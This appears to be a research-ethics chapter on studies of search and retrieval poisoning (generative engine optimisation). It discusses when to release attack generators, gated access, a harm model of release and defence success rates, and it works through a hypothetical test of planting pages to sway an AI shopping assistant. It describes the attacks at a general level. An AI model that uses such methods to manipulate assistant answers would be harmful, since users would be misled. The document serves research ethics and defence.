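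Kumar and Sahaym published nearly everything, including the text of every attack passage and the program that generated it. They say they release the generators only in a form tied to public test questions, but anyone who can run the code can probably replace the questions, so this limit is weak. Full release is still easier to defend here than it would be for the other studies, because the attacks were already public or used standard techniques, can run on an ordinary computer, and target laboratory document collections. Releasing a generator tuned to a product that millions of people use would need a much stronger justification.

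### Who gets through the gate

Gated release, which means sharing material only with approved applicants under stated conditions, can restrict who gets the material, what they do with it, or both. Ghosh and colleagues restricted access rather than use. They reasoned that an honest auditor might need to run the attack on a company's product without permission, just as an attacker would, so a rule about use would block the auditor too. Chen and colleagues instead restrict use, requiring applicants to agree not to deploy the documents or use them to influence real search results.

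Both approaches give access to some people who would misuse the material. Someone planning fraud would sign a promise not to commit it, so the promise mainly helps with honest but careless applicants. The team could enforce it only if it noticed a breach, which is difficult when the texts resemble ordinary web pages. An institutional affiliation is harder to fake than a promise, but a university researcher may sell GEO services on the side.

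Restricting access by institution is too narrow a policy, because it also keeps out people who would use the material well. Ghosh and colleagues suggest the Carnegie Classification as one way to identify research universities, but it covers only American institutions, so a team would need other lists for the rest of the world. Journalists, consumer groups and independent researchers would be excluded in any country. The policy might also exclude Kumar, the lead author of one of the more careful studies of these defences, who gives a high school as an affiliation and would presumably have had to apply through Sahaym, at Washington State University.

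Neither Ghosh and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues say who will vet applicants. A team that does this alone has a conflict of interest, because sharing generously brings citations and refusing can keep a rival from finding a mistake. Someone outside the team, such as a university's research-security office or a small panel from several institutions, should decide doubtful cases. The team can also promise an answer within a month and publish how many requests it has received and refused. Applicants should describe the defence or replication they plan, which is easy for someone with a real project and gives reviewers something to check.

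Restricting access to the files becomes less effective as more people receive them, even when the process is well run. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking the files, through carelessness or otherwise. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10 per cent with five recipients and about 45 per cent with 30. Because the risk grows with the number of recipients, restricting access is better at delaying misuse than at preventing it. The team can discourage leaks by giving each recipient a version with different invented names, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its source.

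For many purposes, a better arrangement is for applicants to send in their defence and for the team to run it on its own computers. The applicants learn how many attack texts the defence caught and how many honest pages it blocked. The team keeps the texts, so it needs to place far less trust in strangers. This takes more work from the team and won't suit a company that refuses to hand over its filter. Defenders also learn less from the results than they would from the texts themselves.

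### How far the case for openness goes

Liu and colleagues give three reasons for publishing. First, the threat is already commercial, as their own $14 purchase suggested. Second, the measurements help defenders more than manipulators, who can buy the know-how. Third, without the measurements, other researchers, companies and policymakers couldn't judge how serious the problem is.

These are good reasons to publish the finding and the numbers, but not a generator, and Liu and colleagues don't use them to justify publishing one. "Attackers already know" can mean that attackers know a weakness exists or that they know how to exploit it cheaply and reliably. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that commercial manipulators know the weakness exists but only partly know how to exploit it that well. A vendor that publishes hundreds of articles without reliably getting its client named could still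 learn a good deal from researchers.

Kumar and Sahaym make a stronger claim, that protection should not depend on secrecy at all. They appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle, the nineteenth-century rule of military cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The rule is sound for designing a defence. If a search filter works only because spammers haven't seen it, it will fail once they work out what it does.

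But the principle doesn't imply that publishing an attack is harmless. A cryptographer who publishes an attack on one cipher can usually tell people to switch to a better one. Kumar and Sahaym say that the real protection for search lies in knowing who supplied each document and having people check disputed ones, but they assume that somebody has already verified the suppliers' identities. That is plausible inside a company but not on the open web, where anyone can start an account, so web search still mostly lacks the protection that is supposed to replace secrecy.

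Their argument that defenders need attacks to test against is much harder to answer, partly because their own survey of 21 published evaluations illustrates it well. For six of the 21, they couldn't tell from the published material whether the attack passages contained the tell-tale question, mostly because they found no public code. They could tell for TrustRAG, one of the filters, only because its developers had released the attack code. The paper describes a default setting that leaves the question out, but the code has no such setting.

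Publishing texts without code can also mislead replicators. The archive published with the PoisonedRAG attack omits the question that starts each planted passage; the released program adds it. Someone who used the archive without the program would unknowingly test a different attack. A team that releases only texts should therefore release them exactly as the search system received them.

Kumar and Sahaym write that "a defense evaluated without [adaptive attacks] is not a defense". They are right that somebody has to run such attacks, but that doesn't mean everybody must be able to download them. A gated release or a hosted test would also have exposed the problem with TrustRAG, provided that the gatekeeper gave the researchers access.

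### What automation changes

The main argument against releasing a generator is that running the attack is cheap, so building the program is the main obstacle for many people, and a release would remove it. Caville and colleagues' experiments took 4,850 calls to language models and 443.6 million tokens, which comes to 39 calls per trial and about 7 million tokens per success. At an assumed average price of $1 per million tokens, a success would cost about $7, which is less than a vendor charges for a set of posts.

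Defending a search product takes more work than manipulating it. Chen and colleagues point out that a manipulator needs only a few coordinated pages, while the product has to check where its evidence comes from every time someone asks a question. They also found that available defences vary in how much they help. They gave three models added instructions to examine and compare sources, based on guidance from OWASP, a software security non-profit. They also tested the models inside the assistant OpenClaw, with its standard settings.

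| Model | Attack success, no defence | With added instructions | Inside OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The instructions stopped between about a fifth and two-thirds of the attacks that had succeeded without them, but nobody had yet adapted the attacks to get around them. OpenClaw made Gemini only slightly easier to manipulate overall, but it raised the success rate of pages that imitated an official institution by 31.8 percentage points.

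Other proposed defences are less developed. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Caville and colleagues tested the ones they suggest. A team that releases a generator in the hope that defenders will catch up should be able to say which defence it has in mind and who will build it.

### A rough calculation

A simple model shows what a team has to believe before it can expect a release to reduce harm. Let *M* be the number of manipulated answers that people receive each month. Releasing a generator raises that number by a share *u* for *t* months. A defence that the release made possible then arrives, ends the increase, and reduces manipulated answers by a share *r* below their original level for *T* months. The increase adds *Mut* answers and the defence removes *MrT*, so

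net change = *M*(*ut* − *rT*).

Suppose the release raises manipulation by 20 per cent for three months, and the defence then cuts it by 10 per cent for a year. The net change is *M*(0.2 × 3 − 0.1 × 12) = −0.6*M*, so the release prevents a little over half a month's worth of manipulated answers. If no defence arrives, *r* is zero and the release adds 0.6*M*. With these figures for *u*, *t* and *T*, the release reduces total manipulation only if the defence cuts it by more than 5 per cent.

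The result depends heavily on assumptions that are easy to overlook.

| Change to the example | Net change |
|---|---|
| None | −0.6*M* |
| No defence follows | +0.6*M* |
| The company would have deployed the same defence six months later anyway | 0 |
| Attackers keep the 20 per cent advantage after the defence arrives | +1.6*M* |
| Manipulation is growing steadily and doubles every year | −1.4*M* |

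The fourth row is the most worrying, because attackers can keep using the generator after a defence appears. If the defence blocks 10 per cent of a total that is 20 per cent larger, manipulation stays 8 per cent above its original level for the whole year. The simple formula holds only if the defence cancels what the release added and also reduces what was there before. A filter aimed at the released generator might do that until someone modified the generator.

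The company row matters because the team has normally already reported the weakness to the company in private. If the company would have built the defence because of that report, the defence is not a benefit of the release. The benefit of publishing an item is the extra reduction it brings compared with publishing everything except that item.

The model also treats all manipulated answers as equally harmful. A team could give more weight to a false claim about a medicine than to one about a keyboard, but it would then need to know which subjects attackers would use the generator for.

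Researchers know little about any of the inputs. Tang and colleagues measured how often assistants cited one network and named its clients, but not how many members of the public received those answers or what the assistants would have said without the network. Nobody seems to have measured *u* for any published search attack. The best figures for *r* come from sandboxes like that of Chen and colleagues, where attackers did not adapt.

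There is some evidence about *T*, and it isn't encouraging. In March 2026 a national television programme in China showed a GEO service getting major assistants to recommend an invented product. Rankings appeared in the titles of 50 per cent of the network's promotional articles on Bilibili in December 2025 and 18 per cent in September 2026. Titles phrased as shoppers' questions became more common instead. One bicycle brand's campaign kept its ranking titles until the end of August, then changed 71 of 80 articles to other forms in the first days of September.

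Tang and colleagues can't tell whether the vendor was avoiding detection or its clients simply wanted something different. Either way, a filter that looked for ranked lists would have lost much of its usefulness within nine months. The number of accounts publishing each month did not fall after the broadcast. They expect signs of coordination between accounts to outlast any style of writing, and they may be right, but they also plan to release the tool that finds those signs. A vendor could use it to check its own accounts before posting. The finding and the general signals help publishing platforms a great deal, but it might be better to share the exact thresholds with the platforms first.

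Given such poor inputs, a team shouldn't use a net figure to justify release. The model is more useful for finding where people disagree. A researcher who favours release and a colleague who opposes it may agree about *u* and *t* but expect quite different things from the company, and they can then ask the company what it plans to do.

### Open-science rules

Many conferences want researchers to share their materials so that others can check the results, but a team that holds back a generator is not necessarily breaking the rules. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) requires every paper to have an appendix listing the artifacts (data, code and other materials) needed to evaluate it, and researchers must make these available when they submit the paper. They may leave something out if they explain why. Accepted reasons include licensing restrictions and preventing adversarial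 use of a method before defences are deployed.

The rule therefore doesn't force anyone to publish an attack generator. But acceptance depends on whatever the team supplied at submission remaining publicly available, so a team that uploads its generator only for reviewers may be committing to keep it public. The upload may also come before the company has had time to respond to the private report. It is safer to submit the evaluation code, the scores and a harmless sample, explain what is missing, and ask the chairs whether reviewers can see the rest in confidence.

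Researchers can also delay the paper. Final versions of papers accepted in the first of the year's two rounds were due on 15 January 2026, and USENIX let researchers request an embargo until the conference opened on 12 August, nearly seven months later. That is more than twice the usual 90 days. An embargo is useful while a company is fixing a weakness, but it does little if nobody expects to fix it.

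The exception for undeployed defences has a similar problem. A complete defence against search manipulation may never arrive, so the exception could justify withholding a generator for ever. A team that relies on the exception should name the defence it is waiting for and set a date, perhaps a year after publication, to reconsider even if nothing has changed.

Secrecy also makes it hard to catch mistakes and, occasionally, dishonesty. The same call for papers invites replication studies, including studies of why a result fails to replicate, and nobody can do these properly without the materials. The team can reduce this problem by publishing a digital fingerprint of the withheld files, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. If the team later shares the files, recipients can confirm that they match the ones used for the paper. An independent researcher could also run the generator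 under a confidentiality agreement and report whether the results match those in the paper.

USENIX asks researchers to justify separately their decision to do the research and their decision to publish it, and its guidelines acknowledge that not publishing finished work is sometimes the most ethical choice. Withholding a whole study should rarely be necessary in search manipulation research, because a team can usually publish the finding and leave out the dangerous parts. It could be the right choice when a study's only new result is a more convenient generator with a slightly higher success rate, since leaving out the generator would leave almost nothing to report.

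## Reviewing a proposed study, with a worked example

A team that finishes a study and then finds that nothing in it is safe to publish has wasted its work and may have harmed people. Someone outside the team could often have foreseen this from the plan. One researcher interviewed for *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025), a study of scientists who probe live networks, similarly wanted somebody else to weigh the risks and benefits, because people who are interested in a topic tend to have a biased view of it.

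### Who can review the plan

University ethics boards can require changes before the work starts. In the United States, government-funded research on human subjects needs approval from an institutional review board. But the board may decline to examine a study further if the team is planting product pages to study software. Sri Ramulu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 24 security researchers and found that most boards lack the expertise to advise on technical designs and usually don't examine them closely. One researcher had seen teams tell their board as little as possible to get an easy approval, and another said that a reply could take three months. Some interviewees who worked outside the United States or in companies had no board to ask.

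Conference committees know the technology much better, but they see a study only after the team has carried it out. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes the ethics review process at three of the four leading security conferences. An ordinary reviewer flags a paper, then one or two members of a research ethics committee read it and ask the authors questions. The committee can only make a recommendation, because the conference chairs decide whether to reject the paper.

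If reviewers think only about the technical content and flag nothing, the ethics committee never looks at the paper. One interviewee suggested checking some papers at random. Another had seen one leading conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and a second conference accept it. Three junior researchers wanted to consult a committee while they were still planning. Such a service had existed but closed because few people used it.

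Reviewers inside a company may know its product and traffic better than any academic, though there is little evidence about how they work. In interviews by Sri Ramulu and colleagues, one researcher called academics overly cautious and industry "dramatically under-cautious". Another, whose company had no ethics department, got a board's approval only by working with a university. A company's reviewers also share its interest in the result. A lawyer at a GEO vendor would ask whether a study could get the vendor sued, but might not ask whether it would take customers from rival sellers.

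Funders can refuse to pay for a study before the team has built anything. Outside the United States, a grant's conditions may be the only reason a team needs ethics approval. But a researcher may write the grant proposal two years before anyone chooses the targets, and the funder may never look at the plan again. The funder could easily fix this by holding back some of the money until somebody has reviewed the detailed design.

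None of these bodies reliably combines early review, technical knowledge and independence. For a search experiment, the best substitute is probably a colleague from another group who understands retrieval systems, has no stake in the paper, and has written authority to stop the study.

### The 2026 USENIX analysis

For its 2026 conference, USENIX required every paper to include an appendix of up to one page on ethics. Authors had to base it on an analysis of stakeholders or justify a different approach. The standard analysis had four parts:

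- **Stakeholders.** Authors list everyone the research might affect, including companies, society at large and the team itself, both during the work and after publication.
- **Impacts.** They describe the possible harms to each stakeholder, starting from the Menlo principles. A violated right counts as a harm even if nobody loses money or suffers distress.
- **Mitigations.** They explain what they did to reduce each harm and which harms remain.
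- **Decision.** They explain why they went ahead with the research and why they decided to publish it.

If weighing harms and respecting rights point to different decisions, the researchers must explain how they chose between them. They should also state and defend any guesses about how likely an outcome is. USENIX warns against picking a decision first and then looking for an argument to support it, and suggests asking how someone not involved in the research would judge the decision.

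The USENIX chairs could reject a paper without review if its ethics appendix was missing, inadequate or wrongly titled. A good appendix didn't guarantee acceptance, because the reviewers also judged the research itself. Approval from a university board didn't guarantee it either, since USENIX does not expect such boards to understand security research well.

Davis and colleagues recommend identifying stakeholders at least twice, first when the team sets its goals and again when it has a detailed design. The second pass matters because the method affects who is at risk. For example, a team could study misleading product pages by interviewing shoppers or by publishing such pages, and the two designs would put different people at risk. Davis and colleagues also count adversaries as stakeholders, which makes a team consider how useful its results would be to a fraudster.

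USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) makes the appendix voluntary for 2027. The organisers say they expect established methods to need only limited analysis, and want to save the effort for research with new or substantial risks. Publishing manipulation content on the live web would surely carry such risks. ACM CCS, another leading conference, follows USENIX's 2026 rule for its own 2026 conference, and tells authors that board approval is neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient. Financial Cryptography and Data Security makes authors responsible for providing clear evidence that their work is ethical, so a team that says nothing about a live test takes a considerable risk.

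### Do ethics sections work?

Sri Ramulu and colleagues read all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024, the last year before any of the conferences required every paper to discuss ethics. Of these, 839 did not discuss ethics, 45 discussed it without a dedicated section, and 270 had a dedicated section. Most of the 839 contained proofs, system designs or similar work that may have raised few ethical questions, so the lack of discussion does not necessarily mean a team was negligent.

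Of the 116 papers that involved human subjects, 102 (88 per cent) discussed ethics, compared with about 21 per cent of the other 1,038 papers. Search experiments usually belong to the second group, even when they reach thousands of people.

Of the papers, 257 discussed vulnerability disclosure and 159 weighed risks and benefits, but only 18 discussed whether the research treated different groups fairly. In the interviews, researchers described much more deliberation than they had published, and they also described projects they had abandoned. A short ethics section is therefore weak evidence that a team thought little about ethics.

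To study the conferences' rules, Hantke and colleagues read 99 calls for papers and 37 review forms. They also searched papers published since 2000 for ethics vocabulary and interviewed ten senior and ten junior researchers. Such vocabulary was largely absent until the late 2000s, but it appeared in 22.3 per cent of the papers from 2024. Sri Ramulu and colleagues' figure for that year is higher, at 27 per cent, probably because reading a paper reveals discussions that a keyword search misses.

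USENIX first required an ethics section in 2025. According to Hantke and colleagues, the conference rejected over 20 per cent of submissions in the first of its two rounds, mainly because the section was missing. A speaker at CSET, a workshop on security experiments, quoted the chairs as reporting 245 rejections in the first round and 105 in the second for breaking submission rules of any kind. Authors evidently learned quickly to include the section, but these figures can't show whether they also learned to design safer studies.

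The main complaint is that compulsory sections become boilerplate. One of the researchers whom Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed feared that requiring a section in every paper would make all the sections less valuable. In *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement*, another researcher called such sections "kind of a fig leaf". Some evidence supports this complaint. Two junior researchers told Hantke and colleagues that they had copied the wording of other papers or had a language model write the section. A senior researcher compared strict enforcement to complicated password rules, which led people to reuse weak passwords.

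Supporters reply that an optional section misses the people who need it most. Hantke and colleagues quote a remark that the papers with the most ethical problems are those whose authors don't realise that ethics applies to their work. The Minnesota researchers who sent deceptive patches to Linux fit that description, because they didn't think of the developers as their subjects. More than half of the 20 interviewees said that writing an ethics section helped them reflect. One had thought more about ethics for USENIX in 2025 than for any other conference, and now starts from that analysis when writing new papers. Another thought copied text was a temporary problem that reviewers' comments could correct.

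Hantke and colleagues agree with the supporters and recommend a compulsory section for every paper, but they would accept the four parts of the USENIX analysis as a short checklist for low-risk work.

The supporters have the better argument about reflection, but it relies on what a few people said about themselves, and people who agree to an interview about ethics probably care about it more than most. Neither team measured whether the sections reduced harm. Each team also included someone with a role in the system under study. Hantke's co-author Ben Stock co-chaired the 2026 USENIX conference, and Sri Ramulu's co-author Tadayoshi Kohno had a chairing role on its ethics committees in 2025 and 2026. Both teams still reported plenty of criticism.

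Reviewers can discourage boilerplate by asking for details that researchers can't copy from another paper, such as how many cases they need, how many strangers they expect to reach, and what would make them stop the study.

### The case: an AI shopping assistant

A hypothetical university team wants to know how easily a dishonest seller could get an AI shopping assistant to recommend a product. In its first draft, the team plans to build an attack generator for all kinds of household goods, publish 200 pages about real and invented products on popular websites, leave them up for a term, and count how often the assistant recommends those products. The team asks a colleague from another department to review the plan.

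The reviewer starts with the purpose. The team says it wants to raise awareness, but earlier studies have already shown that such manipulation is possible. After some discussion, the team finds a consumer organisation that is deciding whether to warn its members about the assistant. It will warn them if a generated page gets a recommendation more than 5 per cent of the times the assistant reads one.

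The team now has a specific decision to inform and a reason to narrow the study. It replaces the general generator with a script that produces pages only for a fixed list of small appliances. The reviewer should withdraw support if the organisation decides to issue the warning anyway, or if someone else publishes a good test of the same version of the assistant.

The team chose the setting to fit the study's purpose. The company behind the assistant sells access to its language model and lets customers supply their own search results, so the team can use a sandbox to save the ordinary pages for each shopping question, add one generated page, and see what the model recommends. The sandbox can't show whether the assistant finds new pages, so the team also plans to put ten short, harmless pages about invented appliances on a popular review site for two weeks. Ten pages can give only a rough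 estimate, but the team mainly needs to know whether the assistant finds any new pages at all.

If the company didn't sell access to the model, the team should test an open model and limit its conclusions to that model. The decision would be harder if the sandbox turned out to be unrealistic, for example because the finished assistant has filters that the model alone lacks. That might justify a public test of persuasive pages, but only for invented appliances and with a new review.

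### How many cases the team needs

In a pilot of 30 sandbox cases, the model recommends the planted product four times, or about 13 per cent. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 31 per cent. That range includes the organisation's 5 per cent threshold, so the pilot can't show whether the true rate is above or below it.

The number of independent cases needed is roughly

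*n* = *z*² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²,

where *p* is the expected success rate, *d* is the acceptable margin of error, and *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. For a rate near 13 per cent and a margin of 5 percentage points,

*n* = 1.96² × 0.13 × 0.87 ÷ 0.05² = 173.8,

so the team needs 174 cases. If the result is again 13 per cent, the interval will run from about 8 to 18 per cent, well above the threshold.

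The pilot may have been misleading. If the true rate is 30 per cent, the same margin requires 323 cases, and 385 are enough for any rate. In a sandbox, the extra cases require only more computing time and more time to read the pages.

The cases have to be independent. The team could take 35 appliances, ask about each in five wordings, and collect 175 answers, but a page that succeeds with one wording will often succeed with the others. If the correlation between answers about the same appliance is 0.5, each answer provides 1 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5), or a third, as much information as an independent one. The 175 answers are then equivalent to about 58 independent cases, and the margin grows to 8.6 points. The interval would start at 4.4 per cent and include the threshold again. Asking one question about each of 174 appliances avoids this problem.

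The right sample size depends as much on the organisation's threshold for acting as on the formula. If the organisation would act only on a rate above 15 per cent, 174 cases would probably be too few to decide, and the team should work out a new sample size before it starts.

### How many strangers a page could reach

One member of the team still finds the sandbox artificial and proposes publishing a persuasive page about an invented kettle, written to match the questions of people who want a quiet one. Assume that 40 people a day ask the assistant about quiet kettles, that the page stays online for 14 days, and that the assistant uses it in 30 per cent of its answers. The expected exposure is

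40 queries per day × 14 days × 0.30 = 168 answers.

If the sandbox rate holds, about 22 of those answers will recommend a kettle that nobody can buy, and the team will learn how well one page works. Collecting 174 cases this way would take 174 such pages, which would affect 29,232 answers at the same traffic. The team can get the same number of cases in the sandbox without misleading any shoppers.

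The harmless pages differ because they are about invented names that almost nobody searches for. Suppose that a stranger types one of these names once in 100 days. No other page mentions the name, so the assistant will almost certainly use the team's page, with a probability of perhaps 0.90. The expected exposure is 0.01 × 14 × 0.90 = 0.126 answers per page, or about one answer for all ten pages together.

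An invented name protects strangers only if the page doesn't also match ordinary questions. A page that describes its product as "the quietest kettle for a small flat" could appear in answers to the 40 daily queries, whatever the kettle is called. The team should ask the assistant the ordinary question every day and take the page down if the page appears in an answer.

The 14-day figure covers only the original page. Some AI search services keep using a stored copy after a page has changed, and Doubao cited the Fudan team's articles for four days after they were deleted. Other websites may copy the text and leave it online for months. A better estimate has a separate line for each version, as in this example for the persuasive page, which assumes 40 queries a day throughout.

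| Version | Days in use | Chance of use | Answers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original page | 14 | 0.30 | 168 |
| Stored copy after deletion | 4 | 0.30 | 48 |
| Copy on another website | 60 | 0.05 | 120 |
| Total | 78 | | 336 |

The copies double the exposure, and the team can't delete them. For the ten harmless pages, even 78 days at a 0.90 chance of use would affect only about seven answers. These are rough estimates, since few outsiders know how often people ask an assistant a particular question. If the team can't find a believable figure for that, it should assume a high one.

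### Permission, content, reporting and release

The university's board replies that the study does not involve human subjects. The team records this and continues with its own analysis. It would have to go back to the board if it recruited shoppers to find out whether they believe the answers.

The company's usage rules don't cover generating false product claims for testing, so the team asks for and gets written permission for sandbox use. If the company refused, the team would have to switch to an open model. The owner of the review site agrees to host the ten harmless pages and tells the moderators about them. If the owner refused, the team would have to find another site rather than post the pages without permission.

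A doctoral student will run the tests and could lose an account if the company changes its mind. USENIX expects junior members of a team to be free to make the decisions that are right for them, so the student must be able to decline the task without losing a place on the paper.

Inside the sandbox, the generated pages may contain invented test results and exaggerated praise. They must not name real brands, give instructions to the model, or claim that an appliance is safe to leave on unattended. Somebody reads every page and checks each brand name against real products. If the model rejected every unfamiliar name, the team could revisit the ban on real brands, but only for the sandbox. On the review site, the title and first sentence of each page state that the appliance does not exist.

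*Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* draws on researchers' own mistakes to recommend testing everything in the laboratory first, then on the system of someone who has agreed to help, and not starting at a weekend, when nobody answers complaints. Even a careful plan can fail, as when one of the researchers probed a million addresses behind a single misconfigured router, which became overloaded and cut off its users. The shopping team therefore publishes on a Monday, starts with two of the ten pages, and gives the site's owner a telephone number that somebody will answer.

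The final result is 24 recommendations in 174 cases, or 14 per cent. The team reports this to the company and sets a publication date 90 days away. The report includes the questions, the failures and half of the successful pages; the team keeps the other half for a retest. It tells the consumer organisation at once that the rate is above the threshold, but not how to write a successful page. If dishonest sellers were already using the same method to promote dangerous appliances, the team would send the company everything and warn the public immediately. The team would also report a reassuring result to the company and publish it, because the consumer organisation needs to know if a warning is unnecessary.

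The team publishes the numbers, a general description of the method, and the code that runs the sandbox. Other researchers can apply for the generated pages, and someone outside the team decides on doubtful requests. The team keeps the script private because no company has promised a defence that releasing it would speed up. It could reconsider once the company had a working defence and the pages no longer succeeded on other assistants. It should withhold more if the same method were shown to work for medicines.

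The revised study can answer the consumer organisation's question without exposing thousands of shoppers, as the first draft would have done. It can't estimate how often people come across such pages in ordinary use, so the organisation's warning shouldn't suggest how often this happens.

### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer should ask a team the following questions before it builds anything, before it publishes a web page, and before it submits the paper. "We don't know yet" is a reasonable answer before a sandboxed test, but it should usually delay the study if the test is on the live web.

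| Question | An answer that should change the study | An answer that should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Who will act on the result, and what result would change their decision? | A smaller or simpler test would be enough for them | Nobody, or they have already decided |
| Which part of the question needs the live web? | Only one part, so the rest moves to a sandbox | None, but the team insists on a public test |
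| How many independent cases are there? | The team counted several wordings of one question as separate cases | The design can't settle the question with any number of cases the team can safely collect |
| How many strangers' answers could the page affect? | The estimate leaves out stored copies, or the page matches ordinary questions | The team can't give an upper limit, and the claim could hurt someone who believes it |
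| Who has given permission? | The team hasn't yet asked the host site | The text makes a damaging claim about a real business that has not agreed |
| What might a believer do, and could they undo it? | They might waste a few minutes, which a plain notice would prevent | They might delay medical treatment or lose money they need |
| Who can stop the test, and how quickly? | Only the lead researcher, who is away at weekends | Nobody, because a vendor controls the accounts |
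| Who will hear about the weakness, and when? | One of the several companies that share it | No company, because the team wants to sell the method |
| What will remain to publish without the generator? | A useful finding, with some texts available on request | Nothing of value |
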